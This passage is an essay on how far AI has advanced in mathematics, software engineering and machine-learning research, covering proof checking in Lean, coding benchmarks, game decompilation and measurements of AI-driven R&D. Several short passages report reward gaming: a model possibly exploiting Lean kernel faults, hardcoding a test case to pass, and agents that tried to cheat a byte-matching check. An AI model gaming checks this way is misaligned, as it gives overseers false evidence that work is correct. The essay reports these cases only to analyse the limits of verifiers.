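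Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have done this alone. He may be right, since Claude's attempt in August fell short and nobody has shown that it would have found the proof without Alpöge. His point supports the ceiling objection only slightly, because people had worked on the problem for 167 years without proving it. Alessandro Maria Masullo, a mathematician, has written more than 900 pages of a different proof without AI, but he says it is far from ready.

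### Navier–Stokes and the October release

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can blow up, meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, checked in Lean, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The search took 88 hours (Awan, *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, 2026), and Live Science put the number of AI agents at about 10,000. If all of them worked throughout, their combined working time was about 100 years.

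The result also drew on human research. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released proofs of blowup for several related equations, with considerable help from AI. Tao (2026) explains that these proofs built on an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who repeatedly add small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow and let the slower motion amplify each one. Live Science reports that Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing about this work before it was published, and that OpenAI denies having seen the work.

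On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result, that blowup can occur with no outside force. They again made heavy use of AI and provided a proof in Lean. Tao (2026) explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof starts with an approximate solution that a computer found numerically. It then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby.

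On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contain solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz wrote in an earlier post, *New Math from OpenAI*, that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them, but none had a known solution, and no mathematician could have attempted 4,000. The release is better evidence than the Riemann proof of what AI can do without a human guide, because a single prompt leaves little room for guidance.

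About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean.

### What the checker leaves open

Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Xena gives the example of a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should say that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3 and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers. The code lets them be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake, because every attempt to prove the statement would fail. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

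Experts can often spot such errors by reading the statement, but some statements rest on very long definitions. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code that Mathlib doesn't contain. Code can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code covers only one of its corollaries.

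The specification gap is much smaller for the Riemann hypothesis. People wrote the formal statement long before Claude proved it, as part of a Mathlib project that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Mathematicians have also combined the proof with earlier Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. This would probably have failed if the formal statement were wrong.

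The kernel can have faults. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and Lean's developers had to repair several in August. A model rewarded in training when Lean accepts its proofs might exploit such a fault instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* not having seen an agent try this unless asked to. As a precaution, Claude wrote a new checker under Breitner's close supervision, along with a formal proof that the checker's method never accepts a false theorem. This checker was among those that accepted the Riemann proof.

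A proof checker cannot assess whether a theorem is worth proving. A few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, Tao (2026) pointed out that solving the problem would hardly change how engineers or weather forecasters work. The problem was valuable because solving it might lead to further advances, and he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that producing proofs may no longer be the main limit on mathematics. If so, choosing good questions will matter more, and it is harder to train AI to do this because it may take decades to learn whether a question was fruitful. Developers could measure how often later proofs use a theorem, but this would only roughly indicate its value.

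It also isn't clear that anyone understands the Riemann proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not mastered large parts of it. He and Claude drafted a version in prose, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it, calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that it isn't a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight.

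Their definition captures much of what mathematicians want from a proof, but people can use a theorem without understanding why it is true. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. The most important point for the ceiling objection is that AI helped prove something people had been unable to prove on their own.

People may also come to understand the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, and it passed the same kinds of check. Rubinstein has used AI to write a 265-page guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements that it doesn't yet prove.

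### Why finding a proof is harder than checking one

The time needed to check a proof grows roughly in proportion to its length, but the time needed to find one by blind search grows exponentially. If there are 10 possible moves at every step, a proof of 100 steps is one of 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences. A computer that could try a trillion sequences could search every sequence of 12 steps, and one a thousand times as powerful could search only up to 15 steps.

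Faster hardware alone therefore helps little, but better judgement can help a lot. If a model could reliably narrow the 10 moves down to the 2 most promising, a trillion attempts would cover nearly 40 steps. Intermediate theorems help even more. Someone who knew how to divide the 100-step proof into ten parts of 10 steps each would need at most 100 billion attempts, since each part has 10 billion possible sequences. Finding the right intermediate theorems is difficult, and much of a mathematician's skill lies in finding them.

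Whether there is a general shortcut depends on P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. If they are right, no method can quickly find every short proof, because finding short proofs is among the hardest of these problems. Some methods could still work well on most of the problems mathematicians care about.

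### Statements that no proof can settle

Some statements have no proof to find. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic and has rules a computer could check leaves some statements undecidable, meaning that it can neither prove nor refute them. For example, the usual axioms of set theory, if consistent, don't settle the continuum hypothesis, which is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line.

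Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every statement, whether it has a proof. A computer that checks all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it will search forever. No formula can give the greatest length a proof might need, because the computer could then stop after checking proofs of that length, which would solve the problem Church and Turing proved unsolvable. Some short theorems therefore have only extraordinarily long proofs.

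These limits apply to people too. A mathematician who reasons from the same axioms can't prove statements those axioms leave undecided, and has just as many possible arguments to search through. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system of the kind he described, a true statement that the system can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human minds escape this limit because a mathematician can see that the statement is true.

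But the mathematician can be sure of this only if they know that the system is consistent, which may be very hard to establish. A machine that assumes the system is consistent can draw the same conclusion. Mathematicians can also adopt new axioms because they find them plausible or useful. A proof checker can't determine whether they are right to do so, but an AI could consider the same reasons. Undecidability and the difficulty of search would limit AI to the human level only if people had already proved nearly everything within reach, and the results of 2026 show that they had not.

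## Software engineering, where running the code gives the verdict

A computer can test a program by running it, but passing the tests only shows that the program worked on the cases somebody thought to test. A proof accepted by a proof checker such as Lean gives a stronger guarantee, because it holds for every case its theorem covers. Software therefore shows how far AI can get when the verifier is fast but imperfect.

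### Writing, running and revising

Suppose a programmer asks an AI model for a Python function that gives the number of days in February. The model might write:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

The programmer has a test suite, which runs the function on chosen inputs and compares the results with the right answers. It covers the years 2023, 2024 and 1900. The function passes on 2023 and 2024 but fails on 1900, and the error message shows that it returned 29 instead of 28. From this the model can work out that it forgot part of the rule, since years divisible by 100 are leap years only if 400 also divides them. It revises the function:

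```
def days_in_february(year):
    leap = year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
    return 29 if leap else 28
```

Now all three tests pass. A coding agent (a model with tools for editing files and running commands) goes through the same cycle on much larger programs. Each round takes as long as the tests do, from milliseconds for this function to hours for a large system.

Developers can use these results for reinforcement learning, just as they can use Lean's verdicts. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, credit recent progress in mathematics and coding partly to this kind of fast, verifiable feedback. Tasks are plentiful because public software projects keep a record of past changes, often with tests that failed before the change and passed after it.

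Reinforcement learning still improves models that have already had a lot of it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that the company made by training Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, further this way. The extra training raised its score from 68.5% to 73.0% on one coding benchmark and from 21.5% to 27.3% on a harder one.

However, training reinforces any code that passes the tests. The model in the example could have added a line that returns 28 when the year is 1900. This would also pass all three tests, but it would give the wrong answer for 2100. Developers can make this trick less useful by hiding some tests from the model, but the hidden tests also cover only a limited number of cases.

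### Why passing tests proves less than a proof

Testing every case is usually impossible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years. Programmers therefore test a sample. If *n* randomly chosen tests all pass, they can be 95% confident that the function fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of inputs, or one in a thousand after 3,000 tests. A service that calls the function a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. The estimate also assumes that users' inputs resemble the test inputs, but attackers deliberately choose unusual inputs to find security flaws.

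Programmers can avoid sampling by proving that a program meets a formal specification on every input, as Claude did for the method behind one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof. The verdict is then as strong as in mathematics, but somebody still has to decide what the specification should require, because running the code can't reveal which answer the user needs. Microsoft Excel treats 1900 as a leap year to stay compatible with an older spreadsheet program, so a programmer who has to reproduce Excel's dates needs the answer 29, which the test above rejects.

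### Rebuilding games from the finished program

Copying an existing program largely avoids both problems. Programmers write a game as source code, and a compiler translates it into the machine instructions that players buy. This translation discards most names and comments, so the finished game is hard to read. In matching decompilation, hobbyists write new source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game when they use the same compiler and settings. They use this code to study glitches, modify games or move them to new machines.

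TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that decompilation suits AI agents because they can check their own work against the original program for hours without a person grading it. This check is stronger than a test suite because if the instructions match, the two programs do the same thing on every input, so there is no need to sample. The check may even be too strict, since source code that behaves correctly can still compile to different bytes.

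Chris Lewis, who decompiles Nintendo 64 games, at first wrote in *Using Coding Agents to Decompile Nintendo 64 Games* that relying solely on an agent "won't get you far". He later automated the whole loop, which he describes in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude*. A script picks the function most likely to match, gives it to Claude with the necessary tools, records the result and moves on. It stops when every function is either matched or marked as too difficult.

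*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a larger project, in which Maurice Heumann spent three months rebuilding a first-person shooter's code with help from other hobbyists. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2, from 2009. After a month, the agents had produced code that ran but did the wrong things. Heumann then added the byte-for-byte check, which the agents initially tried to cheat. The rebuilt code now includes 99% of the game's functions, and 83% match the original exactly. The other functions may work too, but the check can't guarantee it. The project shows that running a program proves little about whether it is correct, and that even a strict check needs protection from the agents being tested.

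Volunteers had already done much of the work on many of the decompiled games in the news. TechSpot reports that some of these projects had five or six years of human effort behind them, and AI completed the last part. But in *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a hobbyist reports starting from scratch on a 2001 Game Boy Advance game and matching 51% of it with Claude's help.

On 15 October 2026, decomp.dev, a website that tracked video game decompilation projects, announced that it was closing. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the site's administrator as writing that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. AI now speeds this up greatly, though the administrator adds that it needs guidance, human input and code reviews. People have also used AI to rush out barely functional versions of games that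 others were still carefully decompiling.

A specification gap remains even here. Lewis, quoted in Willison (2025), writes that a good match should also look like code a developer of the time might plausibly have written, which comparing bytes can't measure. The bigger limitation is that the test needs an exact original, which exists here only because people had already made the game. The same approach works when a bank replaces an old program with a new one that must give the same results, but a new product has no original to compare it with.

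### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

For most software, developers have to rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from the histories of 12 open-source projects. The agent gets the code as it was before a fix, with a description of the problem. The benchmark then runs two sets of tests, according to the research group Epoch AI. One set failed before the original fix and should now pass. The other passed before the fix and should still pass if the agent hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

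These tests can accept a faulty solution because they don't cover the fault, or reject a correct one because, for example, they require an error message that the task never mentioned. Epoch AI once estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. But in February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because some of the problems were in models' training data and partly because many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Even if few tests reject correct solutions, those tests matter more as models improve, because they account for a growing share of the remaining failures.

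OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI investigators supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks to be broken, and that experienced engineers put the share at 34.1%. Some tests were too strict, some missed incomplete fixes, and some task descriptions were vague or misleading. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, only about 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% gets at least 10 percentage points of its score from tasks that don't reliably measure skill.

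### What maintainers would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), into the software. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how often maintainers would merge changes that had passed the tests. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

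The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers were on average 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

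Some rejected changes broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These quality complaints made up a larger share of Claude Opus 4's failures than of its predecessor's. METR also looked for good changes that the tests had rejected and found them in only 1 of 27 tasks. That rate is far lower than OpenAI's audit suggests, but the sample is small and comes from three projects.

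The study probably understates what the models could have done, since they had one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, as human contributors usually can. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The result is therefore stronger evidence that tests miss much of what maintainers want than that AI can't provide it.

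### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a test

Cognition, which also sells a coding agent called Devin, has tried to build a benchmark that measures what maintainers want. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task turning their standards into criteria that a computer can apply. Some criteria are ordinary tests. Others limit which files the agent may change, or use a language model to judge the style. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they detect the fault.

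A change scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion, meaning one that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. In one task, the agent has to route a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. Users would see the same text, but the change still failed because if somebody later redirected the function's output, only the first line would move.

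Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version with larger tasks and more blocking criteria. Some of these criteria check for things a careful programmer would do without being asked. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one part of the code, the agent should also fix the same bug in a similar part. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score in October, at 45.5%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score in Anthropic's own comparison.

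A change can meet every blocking criterion and still lose points for style, so a score of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of the changes met them all, and probably more did. Maintainers wouldn't necessarily reject the rest. Human developers wouldn't necessarily score 100% either. METR's maintainers rejected 32% of changes that their own projects had merged, and in 80% of Cognition's tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally adopted, often because reviewers had found subtle errors.

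The stricter benchmark also separates models that had similar scores before. On version 1.1, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, but on version 2.0 they scored 23.9% and 45.5%. Larger tasks may explain part of this change, but a model that does well on one set of checks can still do much worse on stricter ones.

FrontierCode shows that people can narrow the specification gap by writing down what they want, as Wei observed about verifiable tasks in general. After the 40 hours of work on a task, a computer can grade any number of attempts at it. But an expert has to spend time writing new criteria for the next task.

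### How long a task a model can complete

METR also measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR calls *h* the model's time horizon, which is the value of *t* at which the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon is a measure of task difficulty, and the model itself may take much more or less time than a person. With β = 0.86, a model with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 50-hour tasks.

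When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, at about 50 minutes. It also found that the horizons of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. At that pace, they would have reached about six hours by October 2026. Chan and colleagues write that in 2023 the best systems could complete AI research tasks that take experts seconds, and that the best systems now complete tasks that take experts hours to days. This suggests that progress has at least kept up with the earlier trend.

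A 50% success rate is more useful when a reliable test can pick out a correct solution, because a developer can let the model try several times. Five independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, though real attempts are less independent because a model often repeats its mistakes. Without a reliable test, the developer has to find out which half of the work is wrong, which may take longer than doing the task by hand. This could be one reason open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in an early 2025 study by METR, even though the best models could already solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. Models have improved a great deal since then.

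### Which software tasks a computer can judge alone

Some tasks need no human judgment once people have written the instructions. Cognition gives an example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent has to write a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. One automatic check compares the new version's answers with the original's, and another requires it to run at least 5,000 times as fast on a set of test cases. Many other tasks have to be judged by something outside the computer. The waits in this table are rough illustrations.

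| Task | What gives the verdict | Wait for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild a game's source code | The original program | Seconds |
| Make an existing library faster | The old library and a timer | Seconds to minutes |
| Fix a bug that a test reproduces | The test suite | Seconds to hours |
| Add a feature to a shared project | Tests and a maintainer | Hours to weeks |
| Redesign an online shop's checkout | Customers | Weeks |
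| Change an aircraft's flight controls | Tests, flight trials and a regulator | Months to years |

The wait for customers is partly statistical. Suppose 2% of a shop's visitors buy something, and the owner wants to know whether a new checkout page raises this to 2.1%. To detect such a small difference reliably, the shop has to show each version to more than 300,000 people. With 50,000 visitors a day, that takes almost two weeks, even if an AI designed the page in a minute. Better programming wouldn't make customers arrive faster, though a busier shop would get its answer sooner and a bigger improvement would take fewer visits to detect.

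Engineers can run some of these tests entirely on computers. They can replay recorded traffic to check whether a new server handles yesterday's load before any user depends on it. But the recording can't show how people would respond to a change, because it only captures them using the old version. Maintainability takes even longer to judge, since a design that looks sensible today may prove awkward only when somebody needs to change it years later.

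AI has therefore advanced furthest on software tasks where an existing program or a thorough test suite defines success. The decompilation projects show that it can do such tasks far faster than people, which supports the premise that AI can improve as fast as computing allows. The evidence is weaker for software engineering as a whole, where programmers also have to find out what users want and wait to see whether they got it right.

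## Machine-learning research, where training runs are the experiments

A trained neural network is a program, and developers test it by running it. Research on building better networks therefore fits the definition of a computational domain, as the reply's third premise requires. But it is less convenient than mathematics or ordinary programming. Testing an idea about training requires training a network with it, which can take anything from minutes to months, and the result is a noisy number instead of a pass or a fail.

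### One idea and a small training run

Language models learn by predicting text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if *p* is 1, 0.69 if *p* is 0.5, and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. Researchers average the loss over text kept out of the training data, and a lower average is better.

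In an example research problem from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a researcher has about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, from 1.47 billion in Mandarin to 12 million in Zulu, but may train a model on only 500 million. The goal is the lowest average loss across the nine languages, weighted equally.

One idea is to give every language the same share, about 55.5 million tokens, and to go through the Zulu text more than four times because there is so little of it. The researcher puts the chosen text in a file, and a fixed program uses it to train a model with 33.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Another program measures the loss in each language. If the loss is still high, the researcher might suspect that menus, cookie notices and spam take up too much of the text, filter them out and train again.

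No step in this cycle requires a new measurement of the physical world, because the text is already on disk.

No company can afford to test every idea on a large model. Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further for coding, has over 80,000 times as many parameters as the one in this example. Researchers therefore test ideas on small models, predict how they would perform on a large one, and use only the most promising ideas in the full training run.

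### Extrapolating with scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of smaller training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. A simple version is:

loss = *E* + *a* / *C*^α

Here *C* is the training compute. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model could predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate *E*, *a* and α from the smaller runs.

In the following made-up example, *E* is 1.7 for both methods and the smallest run uses one unit of compute. The existing method has *a* = 1.6 and α = 0.15, and the new one has *a* = 1.5 and α = 0.142.

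| Compute | Loss with existing method | Loss with new method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.300 | 3.200 |
| 100 | 2.502 | 2.480 |
| 10,000 | 2.102 | 2.106 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.901 | 1.911 |

The new method is better in both of the smaller runs and worse in both of the larger ones. A researcher who fitted curves to the small runs would see its advantage shrinking and could reject it without doing a large run. But the prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the new method happened to have a loss of 2.46 instead of 2.48 at 100 units, the fitted curve would predict a loss of 1.895 at a million units, slightly better than the existing method's.

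Extrapolation has worked well in practice. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, most of them far smaller than the leading models of the time, and concluded that developers were building models too large and training them on too little text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla used about the same compute as Gopher and outperformed it.

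That finding concerned model size and the amount of data, which vary smoothly. A new training method may behave differently at scale in ways that small runs don't reveal. Chan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether small experiments will remain informative as the largest models grow. They think further research could improve the extrapolations, which would also affect how much compute limits progress.

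### Noise, cost and the wrong score

Lean returns the same result for a proof every time, but two training runs with the same method usually end with slightly different losses, because training starts from random parameters and often takes the data in random order. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a change to the method really lowers the loss by 0.005. If a researcher does one run with the change and one without, the change will appear to raise the loss about 36% of the time. With *n* runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.01 × √(2/*n*). It takes 32 runs of each version to reduce this error to half the size of the improvement.

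Trying many changes and keeping the best makes the problem worse. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best will typically beat the true average by about 0.025, five times the real improvement above. A careful researcher would repeat the best run before trusting its result, but each repetition uses compute that could have tested another idea.

AI models are still weaker than people at telling real improvements from random variation between runs. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human researchers in their study measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than it. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

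There is also a specification gap, because users want correct answers and working programs, and a method that lowers the average loss may not improve these by much. Researchers also measure performance on benchmarks, which have the same faults as software tests. A model can even learn a benchmark's answers in training, whereas Lean accepts only a valid proof, whether or not the model has seen the theorem before.

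### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Chan and colleagues put the share in January 2025 in the low single digits. The 80% figure counts only lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. It may understate Claude's contribution, because the tracking has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have estimated the share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

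Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026) suggests several reasons: AI may write longer code for the same purpose, researchers may enjoy producing code that contributes nothing to research, and AI may make it easy to write code that is 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code. If an engineer writes as much normal code as before, plus seven times that amount of code that is a tenth as valuable, the total value is 1.7 times what it was.

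In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development (R&D) that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The August figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. The 26% of work that Claude led was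 at level 4, where AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. None of the measured work reached level 5, and Claude at least collaborated with people in more than 90% of it.

To get these figures, Anthropic collected about 15,000 R&D tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories, with 378 at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation levels. If Claude tends to overrate AI's role, the 26% is too high. The increase is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, provided the method stayed the same, but it could look sudden because many tasks passed from level 3 to level 4 within a few months.

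Claude can write over 80% of the code and still lead only 26% of the work, because a person may choose the approach, divide up the problem and correct mistakes while Claude writes the code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote. More than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

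The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI also reached a record in August. This number tracks research more closely than lines of code do. But OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown significantly, so researchers might have run more experiments even without better agents.

METR tried to estimate AI's effect on progress itself, using internal data and staff interviews. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly because AI helped human researchers.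 It judged that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind the estimate, but a doubling is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code.

### Improving a score that somebody else has chosen

AI does best at research when a person has chosen the goal and the way to measure it. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simple example called autoresearch in March 2026. It gives a coding agent the program that trains a small language model. The agent edits the program, trains the model for five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text. It keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and undoes it otherwise, then tries something else. According to Karpathy's instructions, this allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 overnight.

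Karpathy then reported leaving an agent to work for about two days on nanochat, a small language model whose training he had already tuned by hand. The agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that lowered the loss. These also helped a model with twice as many layers, which matters because some of 700 changes were bound to look good by chance. Together, they cut the time needed to train a model as good as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking research.

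Anthropic gives each new Claude model a similar test of how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The program must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Claude therefore far outperforms what a skilled person can do on this task in a day's work or less. This doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times as fast, because the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was.

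Anthropic has also given Claude agents a more open question, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses and designed the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

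The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses. This is a serious limitation, because the purpose of research on small models is usually to learn something about large ones. A method can score almost perfectly and still work only in the setting where the agents developed it.

### Choosing the next experiment

A researcher who chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure this skill separately from programming with TasteVal, a set of eight tasks. In each task, the AI model under test describes an experiment in words, and a second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The model uses the report to choose the next experiment. It never sees the code or the hidden data used for the final score. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, or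 after 120 hours in total. The tasks include selecting training data, training language models and making a model resist malicious prompts.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two of them attempted each task under the same limits and with the same coding agent, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Participants read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret the results. Each AI model attempted each task six times.

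The main result is a compute multiplier. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached after 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. When the model ends with the lower score, the multiplier is based on when the expert reached that score, and it falls below 1. Jaffe and Sherburn take the geometric mean of the multipliers, so a model that is twice as efficient as the expert on one task and half as efficient on another averages 1.

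Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It would therefore typically need about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding it for the human experts too barely changes the result.

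The comparison favours the experts in some ways. It sets their best attempt at each task against the model's average, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. However, every task has a reliable score that usually takes under ten minutes to compute, and real research problems often lack such a score.

*Think Twice* argues that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. The advantage in TasteVal concerns the same skill, though it is about twofold rather than a hundredfold.

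The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no clear acceleration. The trends can differ because a model may reach the expert's score much sooner without going much further by the end.

Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify the originality of 540 of the models' solutions. Most of the weaker ones followed a known recipe, while better ones tended to combine or modify existing methods. None contained a component that was entirely new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions, of which 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified one. The models were no less inventive than people by this measure, but 40 hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something.

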